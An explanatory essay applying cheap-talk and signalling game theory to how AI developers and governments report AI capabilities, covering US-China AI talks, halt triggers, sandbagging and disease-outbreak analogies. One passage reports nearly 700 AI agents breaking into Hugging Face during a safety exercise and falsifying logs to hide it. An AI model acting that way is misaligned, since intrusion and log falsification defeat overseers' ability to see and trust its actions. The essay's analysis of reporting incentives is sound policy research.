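# Strategic reporting in international AI risk assessments: when states and firms tell the truth about AI capabilities

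## Who reports on AI capabilities, and what do they gain by misreporting?

Governments that want to limit the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) depend on others for most of what they know about it. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable systems, are the first to see what a new system can do. Their home governments see part of that, and foreign governments usually see less. Everyone who passes this information on has something to gain or lose from what the recipient believes.

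Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what other people decide, has a family of models in which one party knows something, another has to act on it, and the first chooses what to tell the second. Economists have used these models to explain why a manufacturer offers a warranty or why a worker takes a degree that teaches little, but few papers have applied them to AI assessments. Here, the reporter is the firm or state that knows something about a system's capability, and the decision-maker is the government or group of governments that reads the report and chooses what to do. An assessment body is a panel, institute or agency that stands between the two and publishes findings. A shared assessment is a finding on AI capabilities or risks for several governments to rely on at once.

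### What the reports contain, and who knows what

Most public information about a new system comes from its developer. The large companies publish a system card with a major release. It describes the system, the tests they ran and the safeguards they added. Some also publish risk reports, in which they use test results to argue that the remaining danger is acceptable. The developer picks most of the tests and writes up the results itself.

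*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives a much fuller list of what developers could report, sorted by who would receive it. Only governments would learn about training runs, computing power and planned uses. Test results, accidents, near misses and signs of dangerous capabilities (such as deception or skill at cyberattacks) would also go to independent experts and to other developers that contribute reports of their own. Kolt and colleagues concede that a technique for keeping a model under control is both a safety measure and a capability, so it is unclear who should see it. If developers classify such techniques themselves, they can choose who sees them.

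Since then, legislators and regulators have made part of this a duty. California has the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), and New York has the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect in January 2027. The European Union has a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) says that all three require developers to plan for the risks of internal use, meaning the company's own use before release, and to report on their safeguards and the remaining risks.

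Internal use matters because companies work with their best models for weeks or months before the public hears of them. Anthropic used Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cyberattack skills, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Maheshwari and colleagues recommend a new report whenever a substantially more capable or riskier model enters internal use. They would keep some of the contents, such as indicators of insider threats, mainly for regulators, so even a diligent company would produce one version for officials and a less detailed one for everyone else.

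Government institutes also test some systems themselves. Britain's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, was an early example. Kolt and colleagues record that by 2024 some companies had promised the British government "early or priority access to models". Such a promise can leave the company to decide which version the testers get and for how long.

When a model is in its second month of internal use, the developer's staff can run it without safeguards, and they have seen the tests that went badly as well as those that will appear in the system card. Even they don't know everything it can do, because the capabilities of frontier models are often unpredictable and tests cover only the abilities someone thought to check. A regulator in Brussels or Sacramento may have an internal-use report. An institute has the results of its own tests on whatever version it received. A foreign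 government with no such rights has the previous model's system card and whatever its intelligence service can find. Scientific panels that write for many governments, such as the UN's panel and the one behind the International AI Safety Report, work mostly from published sources.

### The channel between the United States and China

Messages between states are the least settled of these channels. The United States and China began high-level talks on AI dangers in 2023, and in 2024 they agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). The Trump administration at first showed little interest in continuing the talks, but alarm over Mythos in both governments changed that in the spring of 2026.

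In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments held what China's commerce ministry called their first AI dialogue, as part of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At a summit in Washington within days, they announced a standing dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and, separately, a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which match almost word for word, except that the US statement uses "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese statement uses "AI".

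Little is publicly known about what the two sides exchange. The White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would tell the other, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek article on the deal, notes. By mid-November, it was still not public who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

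US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a few more details in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, and he described the channel as a direct way to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The public descriptions mention no obligation for either government to tell the other what its best systems can do.

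In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that before the two governments could alert each other to serious AI incidents, both would need domestic rules requiring big companies to report them, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. He thought a likely trigger was an autonomous AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models had already penetrated Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on incidents that do grave physical or economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally setting off a cyberattack that forces a hospital to close. The governments would share very different reports under these two thresholds.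 The Hugging Face break-in clearly meets Triolo's, but it's doubtful whether it meets Chan's.

The receiving government could check only some alerts. If a Chinese agent breaks into an American server, the Americans can inspect the server. If a Chinese laboratory loses control of a model but contains it inside its own building, the Americans have only what Beijing tells them, which may be nothing.

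The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi Jinping would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but gave no further details (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). Bessent added the same day that the two had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. None of the written statements released after the talks included that understanding (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), and neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). A Taiwanese report said the two sides had scheduled the next AI dialogue for 27 November (聯合新聞網, *中美人工智慧對話 登場*).

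### Reasons to understate and reasons to overstate

A developer has reason to understate its system's capabilities whenever a finding of high capability would hurt its interests. This incentive is strongest near a halt trigger, a capability level that obliges the developer or state to stop or pause once someone finds that a system has reached it. A company close to that level can understate capability without writing anything false, by testing halfheartedly, giving the model too few attempts or stopping before the hard tasks. This is usually called sandbagging, a term that covers both deliberate underperformance and weak testing that makes a system look less capable than it is.

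A company that reports on an AI system's capabilities often also sells the system. Investors and customers pay for capability, and they read system cards too. The company may therefore gain by overstating capabilities while it is raising money, or by understating them while it waits for a regulator's decision, depending on whose reaction matters most at the time. Even a warning can promote a model, because a statement that it is dangerously good at breaking into computers also implies that it is highly capable. An outsider cannot tell from the wording alone whether such a statement is caution or promotion.

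Kolt and colleagues argue that a duty to report test results could deter developers from sacrificing safety for speed. That's plausible, but the duty works by making bad results damaging to developers, which also gives them a reason to avoid finding any. The argument is incomplete without some reason to think that the results will be accurate.

States have similar incentives to misreport. A government may understate what its laboratories have achieved to avoid a halt to AI development, or to avoid giving a rival grounds for tighter export controls. It may also overstate their achievements to deter the rival. Game theorists measure such incentives as bias, the gap between the action the reporter wants and the action the decision-maker would choose if it knew everything.

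The 2024 talks in Switzerland show a decision-maker reacting to bias, or at least to suspected bias. The American delegation warned about AI running out of control. The Chinese delegation dismissed this as academic and turned to US export controls, according to four people present who spoke to the Los Angeles Times. Jake Sullivan, national security advisor under President Biden, said that Beijing naturally sees any American initiative to limit a capability as a trap. The Chinese side gave little weight to whether the warning was true and focused on what the Americans would obviously gain if China believed it.

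American officials have given their counterparts reason for that suspicion. Bessent said in November that US laboratories must keep their technological lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). A government that holds this view would gain far more from a finding that halted the other side's laboratories than from one that halted its own. Governments also talk differently at home. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the September dialogue took place while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails.

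Officials also report on their rivals, with the same motives. While explaining that Washington was tightening its chip restrictions, Bessent said China's effort to build its own chips was "probably many years behind". KJZZ reported that on the same day Trump, describing the downside of not selling, told reporters that China makes chips too and would make its own. Both statements can be true, but each man chose the one that supported his point.

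A reader who ignores these motives will misread the reports, but the motives don't prove that any particular firm or government has misreported.

### How a report changes a belief

The decision-maker's prior is its belief before it receives a report. Bayes' rule is the formula for updating that prior to a posterior, which is its belief after taking account of both the report and the reporter's motives.

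Here is a small case with made-up numbers. A government thinks that 20 of every 100 systems like the one in front of it have passed some danger threshold and 80 have not, so its prior is 20%. Each developer knows which side its own system is on and reports either "above" or "below". Developers that are below the threshold always report truthfully. When the government hears "below", the chance that the system is in fact above the threshold is:

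posterior = (prior × share of above-threshold developers that report "below") ÷ (share of all developers that report "below")

If everyone is honest, the numerator is zero, and so is the posterior. If half of the 20 dangerous cases hide, the government hears "below" 90 times in 100, and 10 of those reports are false. The posterior is then 0.10 ÷ 0.90, or about 11%. If all 20 hide, the government hears "below" every time and the posterior stays at 20%. The report is the same in all three cases, and the posterior differs only because the government's belief about how developers behave differs.

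That belief must be part of an equilibrium, which is a set of strategies and beliefs in which nobody gains by acting differently and the beliefs fit how the others behave. Suppose that the government imposes limits whenever its posterior is above 15%, that developers care only about avoiding limits, and that lying has no downside for them. Universal honesty is then not an equilibrium, because if the government believed every report of "below", a developer above the threshold could escape the limits by sending one.

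Suppose that every developer reports "below". The posterior stays at 20%, which exceeds the government's tolerance of 15%, so the government restricts them all. No developer does better by admitting "above", provided the government would believe the admission. This has to be assumed, because Bayes' rule doesn't determine what the government should believe after a report that nobody sends. The result is an uninformative equilibrium, in which the reports do not depend on the truth and the government ignores them. The 80 developers with harmless systems are restricted too, because the government can't tell their true reports from the 20 false ones. If its tolerance were 25%, the government would restrict nobody, including the 20 developers it should restrict.

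### Four kinds of report

The developers in the example could only make statements. Real reporters can often do more, and most of their options differ in whether the decision-maker can check the report and whether the reporter committed itself before it knew how things would turn out. In the table, the example of cheap talk comes from the November summit, and the other three examples are hypothetical.

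| Kind of report | Can it be checked? | Commitment in advance? | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk | No | No | An official tells an interviewer that two leaders agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI |
| Verifiable evidence | Yes | No | A developer looks at its test results, then gives a regulator some of them with the code and data to rerun the tests |
| Pre-announced test | Yes | Yes | A developer names the test and the pass mark before training ends, and an institute publishes the result either way |
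| Costly signal | Not at the time | Yes, by staking something | A developer that reports "below" posts a large bond and forfeits it if later tests show otherwise |

Cheap talk is a statement that binds nobody, cannot be checked, and sacrifices nothing for the speaker to make. The understanding on military AI comes close, though a leader who broke it openly would lose some credibility. When both parties want the same outcome, honest reporting can be an equilibrium even without checking. Two governments that both want to stop a runaway agent from shutting down hospitals are closer to this situation than two governments comparing their best models. This reasoning suggests that an incident alert is more believable than a statement about capabilities sent over the same line.

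Verifiable evidence is information that a reporter can withhold but not forge. Kolt and colleagues ask for something close to this when they request evaluation results together with the underlying code and data. The reporter can still choose which results to submit, so a regulator could rerun every test it receives and never learn of the others. Announcing a test in advance removes the choice of what to publish, but the reporter still chooses which test to run. Economists study that choice as Bayesian persuasion.

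Costly signals fit the two questions less neatly. An action is a costly signal if it would cost a dishonest party more than an honest one. The bond qualifies because a developer that knows its system is below the threshold expects to get its money back, while one that is bluffing expects to lose it. Withholding a model is also expensive, but it doesn't meet this test. A company that withholds a model because it is too powerful, as the Los Angeles Times described Anthropic doing with Mythos, gives up revenue, and an outsider might take that as proof of the model's power. But a company that withheld a mediocre model to look formidable would give up less, because a mediocre model earns less. The honest company therefore loses more than the dishonest one, the reverse of what a costly signal requires. This is no reason to doubt what Mythos could do, but the proof has to come from something other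 than the decision to withhold it.

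## How much can a report convey when lying costs nothing?

Governments can always fall back on cheap talk, because it needs no treaty, test or bond. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that cheap talk can convey information between parties who partly disagree, but only imprecisely, and that it becomes less precise as they disagree more. Their model is not specific to AI and applies to any informed party advising an uninformed one. The capability scores and restriction levels below are invented to illustrate it.

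Let a system's capability be a number t between 0 and 1. The reporter knows t, while the decision-maker thinks every value equally likely. The reporter sends a message, and the decision-maker then chooses a level of restriction a, also between 0 and 1. The decision-maker wants restrictions equal to capability, and the reporter wants them lower by the bias b. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the restrictions it gets and the ones it wanted:

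decision-maker's loss = (a − t)²

reporter's loss = (a − (t − b))²

Economists call this the uniform-quadratic case. With b = 0.05, the two sides mostly agree. Both want tighter restrictions on more capable systems, and a developer would dislike restrictions far too light for its system, perhaps because it fears an accident. But if a reporter instead wants the lightest possible restrictions whatever its system can do, its statements about a single capability convey nothing, as Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008) note in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*.

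### Why exact numbers fail and ranges survive

Suppose the decision-maker believes every reported score. A developer whose system scores 0.60 wants restrictions set for a score of 0.55, so it reports 0.55 and gets them. If the decision-maker knows the bias and adds 0.05 back, the developer will report 0.50 instead. Each correction leads the developer to understate more, so full honesty is not an equilibrium for any bias above zero.

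This depends on capability being continuous, because on a continuous scale the reporter can always shade the number slightly. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, gives an example in which the only possible levels are 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. With a bias of 3/16, misreporting by one step puts the reporter 1/16 from what it wants instead of 3/16, so it lies. With a bias below 1/8, misreporting by one step would leave it further from what it wants than the truth would, so honesty could survive.

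Reports can't be nearly exact either. Suppose one report leads to restrictions of 0.50 and another to 0.52. A developer that is indifferent between them wants 0.51, so its system scores 0.56. Every developer above 0.56 prefers the report that leads to 0.52. But a decision-maker who hears that report then knows that the system scores at least 0.56, and would never choose 0.52. Two reports can coexist only if they lead to clearly different decisions, so only a limited number of reports can affect the decision.

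The developers that send the same report form an unbroken range, because if developers with systems at 0.3 and 0.5 both do best with a certain report, so does one with a system at 0.4. Crawford and Sobel proved that every equilibrium has this form. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects errors in the proof and leaves the theorem unchanged.

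A developer exactly on the boundary between two ranges must be indifferent between the two reports. If it preferred the lower one, so would developers slightly above it, and the boundary would lie higher. The decision-maker answers each range with its midpoint, so the restrictions that the boundary developer wants must lie halfway between the two midpoints:

t − b = (midpoint of range below + midpoint of range above) ÷ 2

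If the range below has length L and the one above has length U, the midpoints are t − L/2 and t + U/2. Their average is t − (L − U)/4, so L − U = 4b. Each range is therefore longer than the one above it by four times the bias.

With N ranges, of which the shortest has length s, the lengths add up to Ns + 2bN(N − 1), and this total must equal 1. Since s has to be positive, N ranges are possible only if

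b < 1 ÷ (2N(N − 1))

Two ranges need a bias below 0.25, three need one below 0.083, and four need one below 0.042.

### An example with three ranges

At b = 0.05, the reporter can therefore convey at most three ranges, with cuts at 0.533 and 0.867. The decision-maker imposes a restriction of 0.267 on systems in the lowest range, 0.700 on those in the middle range and 0.933 on those in the highest.

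The developer at 0.60 still wants 0.55, but no report will get it that. If it claims to be in the lowest range, it gets 0.267, which is laxer than it wants, so it truthfully reports the middle range. Developers tell the truth about their range because they can't lie by a small amount. The exact wording of a report doesn't matter. A developer that reports "0.31" conveys only that it is below 0.533, because every developer in the lowest range would be equally willing to report 0.31.

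When a reporter wants to look weak, its admissions of high capability are more precise than its claims of low capability. "Above 0.867" narrows the system down to the top 13% of the scale, while "below 0.533" covers more than half of it. The pattern reverses for a reporter that wants to look strong, such as a state trying to deter a rival. The cuts then fall at 0.133 and 0.467, so its claims of low capability are the more precise ones. The model assumes the decision-maker knows which way the reporter leans, which is necessary for interpreting a report. A company that overstates to investors one month and understates to regulators the next doesn't fit this assumption well.

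The report reduces the average variance of the decision-maker's belief from 0.0833 to 0.0159, so cheap talk removes about four fifths of the uncertainty. The remaining uncertainty hurts the developer too. Its expected loss is 0.0184, but would be only 0.0025 if the decision-maker could rely on exact numbers. Before learning its own score, the developer would therefore commit to honest reporting if it could.

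| Bias | Most ranges possible | Lowest range | Highest range | Remaining variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0 to 0.263 | 0.977 to 1 | 0.0033 |
| 0.02 | 5 | 0 to 0.360 | 0.960 to 1 | 0.0065 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0 to 0.533 | 0.867 to 1 | 0.0159 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0 to 0.700 | 0.700 to 1 | 0.0308 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0 to 0.900 | 0.900 to 1 | 0.0608 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.0833 |

At a bias of 0.25 or more nothing gets through, although the two sides still agree that more capable systems need tighter restrictions.

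How much a report can convey depends on the size of the developer's bias relative to the decision-maker's uncertainty. Suppose both sides know from published tests that a system's capability is between 0.4 and 0.6. A bias of 0.05 is then a quarter of the remaining uncertainty, which is large enough that the developer's statement adds no information. Unverifiable statements are therefore most useful to a government that knows very little, and much less useful to an institute that has already tested the system.

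The model also suggests that a regulator can't determine what a report means by designing the form. Suppose the form has three equal boxes, with cuts at 0.333 and 0.667, and the regulator at first assumes the ticks are accurate. A developer at 0.35 wants restrictions of 0.30, so it ticks the lowest box, as does every developer up to 0.383. When the regulator notices, it tightens the restrictions for each box, and the developers adjust again. Although the printed form stays the same, the cuts developers actually use move to 0.383 and 0.717, then to 0.421 and 0.754, and eventually settle at 0.533 and 0.867.

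Reducing capability to one number probably makes cheap talk look less useful than it is. Wolitzky presents a model by Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods and wants to sell one, no matter which. The buyer can believe the seller about which good is better, because the seller gains equally from either answer. This report raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3 and also benefits the buyer. Similarly, a developer that wants light restrictions overall might credibly say that its model is better at cyberattacks than at biology, provided that the regulator responds by shifting scrutiny from biology to cyberattacks without increasing the total. Wolitzky doubts that such equilibria are robust, because the reporter must be exactly indifferent between its messages. If the developer minds scrutiny of its cyber work even slightly more, it could say that its model is better at biology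 whether or not that is true.

### Several equilibria from the same facts

The three ranges are the best that cheap talk can do at b = 0.05, but the parties may not reach that equilibrium. An uninformative equilibrium always exists, because a reporter that expects to be ignored gains nothing by telling the truth. There is also an equilibrium with two ranges, cut at 0.6, which leaves a variance of 0.0233. More generally, there is exactly one equilibrium for each number of ranges up to the maximum, under a regularity condition that the uniform-quadratic case meets (Sobel, 2007, *Cheap Talk*, lecture notes).

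This makes it hard for outsiders to tell why communication failed. When the Chinese delegation dismissed the American warning about runaway AI in 2024, the two governments' interests may have been too far apart for any statement to convey information. Or their interests may have been close enough, but the governments were stuck in an equilibrium where neither listens. More talking could help only in the second case.

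Researchers usually analyse the equilibrium with the most ranges. Crawford and Sobel showed that, before the reporter learns its information, both parties expect to do better in that equilibrium than in the others. Chen and colleagues find this a weak reason for choosing it, because the reporter already has its information when it speaks, and some reporters would then rather convey nothing. In the example, a developer at 0.55 wants the decision-maker to choose 0.5. The decision-maker does so when the report conveys nothing, but chooses 0.7 for that developer in the three-range equilibrium.

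Chen and colleagues propose a different test, which they call "no incentive to separate". They apply it to the reporter with the lowest score, because their reporter wants a higher action than the decision-maker does. Here the reporter wants lighter restrictions, so the test applies to the developer with the highest capability, 1. An equilibrium passes if this developer does at least as well in it as it would by credibly revealing its capability. Such an admission seems believable because it goes against the developer's interest. If believed, it brings restrictions of 1, which is 0.05 above the 0.95 that the developer wants. The three-range equilibrium passes because it brings restrictions of 0.933, which is closer to 0.95. Restrictions are 0.8 with two ranges and 0.5 with no division into ranges. Both are further from 0.95 than 1 is, so the developer would rather reveal its capability, and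 both equilibria fail.

Chen and colleagues also give a more formal argument, which adds a small chance that the reporter is simply honest and the decision-maker simply trusting, or a small cost of lying, and then shrinks that chance or cost towards zero. Among equilibria in which higher scores never lead to lower reports, only the kind that passes their test survives. *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* (Gordon, Kartik and colleagues, 2022) reaches the same outcome through a learning process in which each side repeatedly adjusts to what the other did last, much as the regulator and the developers did with the form. It also has to assume that higher scores never lead to lower reports. Two governments that read each other's numbers as code for something else would violate that assumption, so the case for the most informative equilibrium is weakest where trust is already low.

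### What people do in the laboratory

Cai and Wang tested the model with students playing for money at the University of California, Los Angeles (*Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, working paper, 2003; published as *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, 2006). One player, the reporter, saw a secret number, which was 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 with equal probability, and sent the other a message about it. The other player then chose an action from 1 to 9 and earned most by matching the number. The reporter earned most if the action exceeded the number by a set amount, the bias. Both players knew the bias, which was 0.5, 1.2, 2 or 4. No two students were paired more than once.

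In the most informative equilibrium, messages are completely honest at a bias of 0.5, because the possible secret numbers are two apart, and convey nothing at a bias of 4. The table compares the correlations in that equilibrium with those Cai and Wang measured. A correlation of 1 means the message or action follows the secret number perfectly, and 0 means it is unrelated.

| Bias | Number and message, predicted | Number and message, actual | Number and action, predicted | Number and action, actual |
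|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.21 |

The main prediction held up well, since players conveyed steadily less information as the bias grew. But for every bias above 0.5, the messages were more truthful than the theory predicts, which economists call overcommunication. The extra truth often didn't help the decision-makers. At biases of 1.2 and 2, their actions followed the secret number slightly less closely than in equilibrium, because the players interpreted one another's messages in different ways.

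At a bias of 4, the decision-makers would have done better to ignore the messages. They averaged 65.8 points a round and could have expected 71.6 by always choosing 5. The reporters earned 36.9, where the theory predicts 29.5. The messages did contain useful information, though. Cai and Wang calculated what different strategies would earn against the messages students actually sent in a 31-round session. Believing every message would have earned an expected 58 points, ignoring them all 72, and discounting them optimally 77. Groseclose (2021) reanalysed the experiment and found that reporters systematically pulled decisions in the direction they wanted. If the decision-makers had been rational, they would have corrected for the bias, and it would have had no effect on average.

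Later experiments have mostly confirmed both halves of the result. Minozzi and Woon (2025), in *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games*, review 25 years of experiments and find that less information gets through as preferences diverge, but with little or no sign that reporters use ranges as the theory predicts. Reporters tend to add some amount to the true number, which a decision-maker could subtract. *Cheap Talk Games*, a replication with Taiwanese subjects, also found that reporters conveyed more information than the theory predicts, but behaviour came closer to the theory when the game had three possible numbers instead of five. This suggests that some of the extra honesty comes from the game's difficulty.

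Language models overcommunicate even more. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Amiri-Margavi and colleagues, 2026) gave the reporter's role to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B, and collected 12,000 messages. The model saw a number between 0 and 1 and was told to prefer an action that exceeded it by a set amount, the bias. The researchers scored the messages from 0 (no information) to 1 (full revelation). At a bias of 0.01 the models scored 0.94, compared with 0.53 in the most informative equilibrium. At a bias of 0.12 they scored 0.78, compared with 0.18. They mostly reported the true number plus the bias, and telling them to maximise their own payoff rather than to be honest made little difference.

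These scores assume that the reader has learned from the data how the messages relate to the truth, and no live opponent responded to the models. Llama failed 14 of 15 questions that checked whether it understood the game, although leaving it out barely changes the result. All four models are well behind the frontier of late 2026. A company that used such a model to draft its risk report would still decide what to publish.

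### Would states and firms be as candid?

None of these players was a government or a company, and whether their honesty carries over to one depends on what caused it. If students tell the truth because lying feels wrong, the officials and engineers who write reports might share some of that reluctance. If students tell the truth because they misjudge their opponents, less of their honesty should carry over, since an organisation with lawyers and analysts should misjudge less.

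Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, designed an experiment to separate these explanations. A reporter saw one of two colours and could name either or stay vague, in a game where the theory predicts no communication at all. Two students shared each role and sent each other advice on how to play, which revealed what they expected the other side to do. The great majority of truthful messages were the most profitable choice given those expectations, though the expectations were often wrong. Honesty in a separate task with no opponent poorly predicted honesty in the game. Reporters also behaved much the same whether or not the round counted towards the other side's pay, so concern for the other side had little effect.

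On this evidence, candour in experiments comes mostly from mistaken beliefs, which experience might correct. Cai and Wang saw no clear learning over 31 rounds, but they note that an earlier experiment by Blume and colleagues found it over 60 rounds, when players met the same opponents repeatedly and could see how other pairs had fared. Reporters revealed what they knew less often, and decision-makers became less gullible. Governments and AI developers also deal with the same counterparts for years. But the students learned the secret number after every round, while a government may never find out whether a rival's statement about its laboratories was true, so it could go on misreading rivals' statements for a long time.

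Designing a reporting system that relies on firms or states being more honest than their interests suggest would be unwise. The finding that reports convey less information as bias grows has much better support, and there is no obvious reason it should apply only to students. The losses at a bias of 4 matter for governments too, because a ministry that partly believes a strongly biased report can do worse than one that ignores it.

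## What happens to honesty when a finding triggers a halt?

In Crawford and Sobel's model, a developer can credibly report a range because it agrees with the government that more capable systems need tighter restrictions. A halt trigger can remove that agreement because it leaves only two outcomes, stopping or continuing, and the developer may prefer to continue however capable its system is.

The developers in the first example, who cared only about avoiding limits, were already in this position, and the government ignored their reports. Such a developer always chooses the report that makes a halt least likely. It will use two different reports only if they make a halt equally likely, so its choice between them can't affect the decision.

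Economists call such motives transparent, because what the reporter wants doesn't depend on what it knows. Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, found that such a reporter can still gain credibility by making the information that favours it less precise. This doesn't help when governments face a single yes-or-no decision, but it can when they have more options.

In a hypothetical example, a model is dangerous at either cyberattacks (probability 0.7) or biology (0.3). Governments will disable one skill if they are at least 80% sure that it is the dangerous one, and otherwise they will halt the whole model. The developer loses 10 if they disable the cyber skill, 20 if they disable biology and 50 if they halt the model. If governments believed every report, the developer would always blame cyber. Suppose instead that the developer reports every cyber danger truthfully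 and also blames cyber in about 58% of biology cases. Governments that hear "cyber" are then 80% sure, which is exactly their threshold, so either response is acceptable to them. If they halt the model a quarter of the time, the developer's expected loss from saying "cyber" rises to 20, the same as from saying "biology", and it has no reason to lie more often. Without any report, governments would halt the model and the developer would lose 50.

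A seller can be believed about which of two goods is better, and *Clearly Biased Experts* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2008) studies comparisons of this kind. But a halt trigger depends only on whether a system has crossed one threshold, so there is nothing to compare.

### When the developer fears its own system

Honesty can return if continuing would hurt the developer too. It will admit that its system is dangerous if

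its own expected harm from continuing > its cost of halting

Here, a developer considers harm to strangers only as far as it affects the developer, through lawsuits, lost customers or conscience. A state also considers harm to its own citizens.

In this example, the chance that a system is dangerous is 0.3, and only the developer knows whether it is. Governments halt when their belief in danger is above 0.2, as they would if failing to halt a dangerous system were four times as bad as halting a harmless one. Developers of dangerous systems expect different amounts of harm to themselves, spread evenly between 0 and 100, and governments don't know how much harm any one developer expects. Developers of harmless systems always report "safe", and governments update their belief by Bayes' rule, as before.

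If a halt lowers a developer's payoff by 50, half of the developers with dangerous systems admit the danger. The other half say "safe", as do the 70% of developers whose systems are harmless. After a "safe" report, governments therefore put the probability of danger at 0.15 ÷ 0.85, or 0.176, and let the system run. Of every 100 systems, they stop 15 dangerous ones and let the other 85 run, 15 of which are dangerous.

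If the cost of a halt rises to 70, perhaps because it lasts longer, only 30% of developers with dangerous systems admit the danger. Governments then believe that a developer reporting "safe" has a dangerous system with probability 0.21 ÷ 0.91, or 0.231. That is high enough that they halt every system whatever its developer reports, including all 70 harmless ones. The change is abrupt, because reports are useful only while at least 42% of developers with dangerous systems admit the danger, which requires a halt to cost them no more than about 58.

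More tolerant governments would make the opposite mistake. If they halted only above 0.35, they would accept a report of "safe" at either cost and miss 21 dangerous systems instead of 15.

### The same choice in disease outbreaks

States face a similar choice when they discover a disease outbreak. If they report it, the World Health Organization (WHO) may send help, but other countries may ban their exports and travellers. When Peru reported cholera in 1991, its neighbours immediately banned imports of its food. Peru lost $790 million in food sales and tourism, far more than the disease itself cost the country, according to *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2007).

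Their model has three players. A country decides how hard to look for outbreaks and whether to report one, WHO decides how much medical help to give, and trading partners decide how severe their sanctions should be. WHO cannot lift the sanctions, and the trading partners ignore the damage they do to the country. If sanctions follow only a report, the country reports when

cost of sanctions ≤ (chance of an epidemic without help − chance with help) × deaths at home

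with deaths valued in the same units as lost trade. As with a halt, the country compares what a report costs it with the harm to itself that the report prevents.

Trading partners sometimes also impose sanctions on countries that have reported nothing, for fear of an undetected outbreak. This encourages reporting, because a country that stays quiet faces sanctions too, and reporting adds only the difference between the two levels. In the halt example, governments could impose monitoring that costs 20 on every developer that reports "safe". A halt that costs 70 would then be only 50 worse than hiding the danger, and half of the developers with dangerous systems would again admit it. The 70 harmless developers would also pay for monitoring.

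Better tests can also lead countries to report less and spend less on looking for outbreaks. When a positive result is more reliable, trading partners react to it more harshly and worry less about countries that report nothing, so a country that reports an outbreak fares even worse compared with one that stays silent. Malani and Laxminarayan stress that this is possible rather than inevitable, and the published version of the model, *Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (2011), keeps the result. Similarly, if better tests made governments quicker to halt AI development, a developer might test less, which is one form of sandbagging.

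The Chinese government's handling of SARS in 2002 and 2003 fits the model. WHO's monitoring system picked up signs of an outbreak in southern China on 27 November 2002, but the government dismissed WHO's request for information (Ge 2025, *Empowered by Information*). It confirmed the outbreak only in February, after Hong Kong media had reported it and WHO had asked again. SARS went on to infect more than 8,000 people and cost the world economy an estimated $30 billion to $100 billion, according to *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags*.

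One famous case can't establish how common concealment is. *Concealing Disease* (2019), by the political scientist Catherine Worsnop, used data on how promptly states reported outbreaks from 1996 to 2014, and found evidence that unwillingness as well as inability delays reports. Field epidemiologists in *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* named shortages of staff and diagnostic equipment among the major barriers. A late report therefore doesn't prove concealment, and an AI developer may likewise report a capability late because its tests missed it.

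Meningitis in Africa offers a better test because governments first had more reason to hide cases, then more reason to report them. After an outbreak at the 1987 Hajj, Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to be vaccinated, and officials reportedly focused on travellers from countries where the disease was endemic. The vaccine cost $55, more than many pilgrims could afford, so governments had reason not to draw attention to their cases. In 1996 an international group began supplying subsidised vaccine to countries that could show their weekly cases had passed an epidemic threshold.

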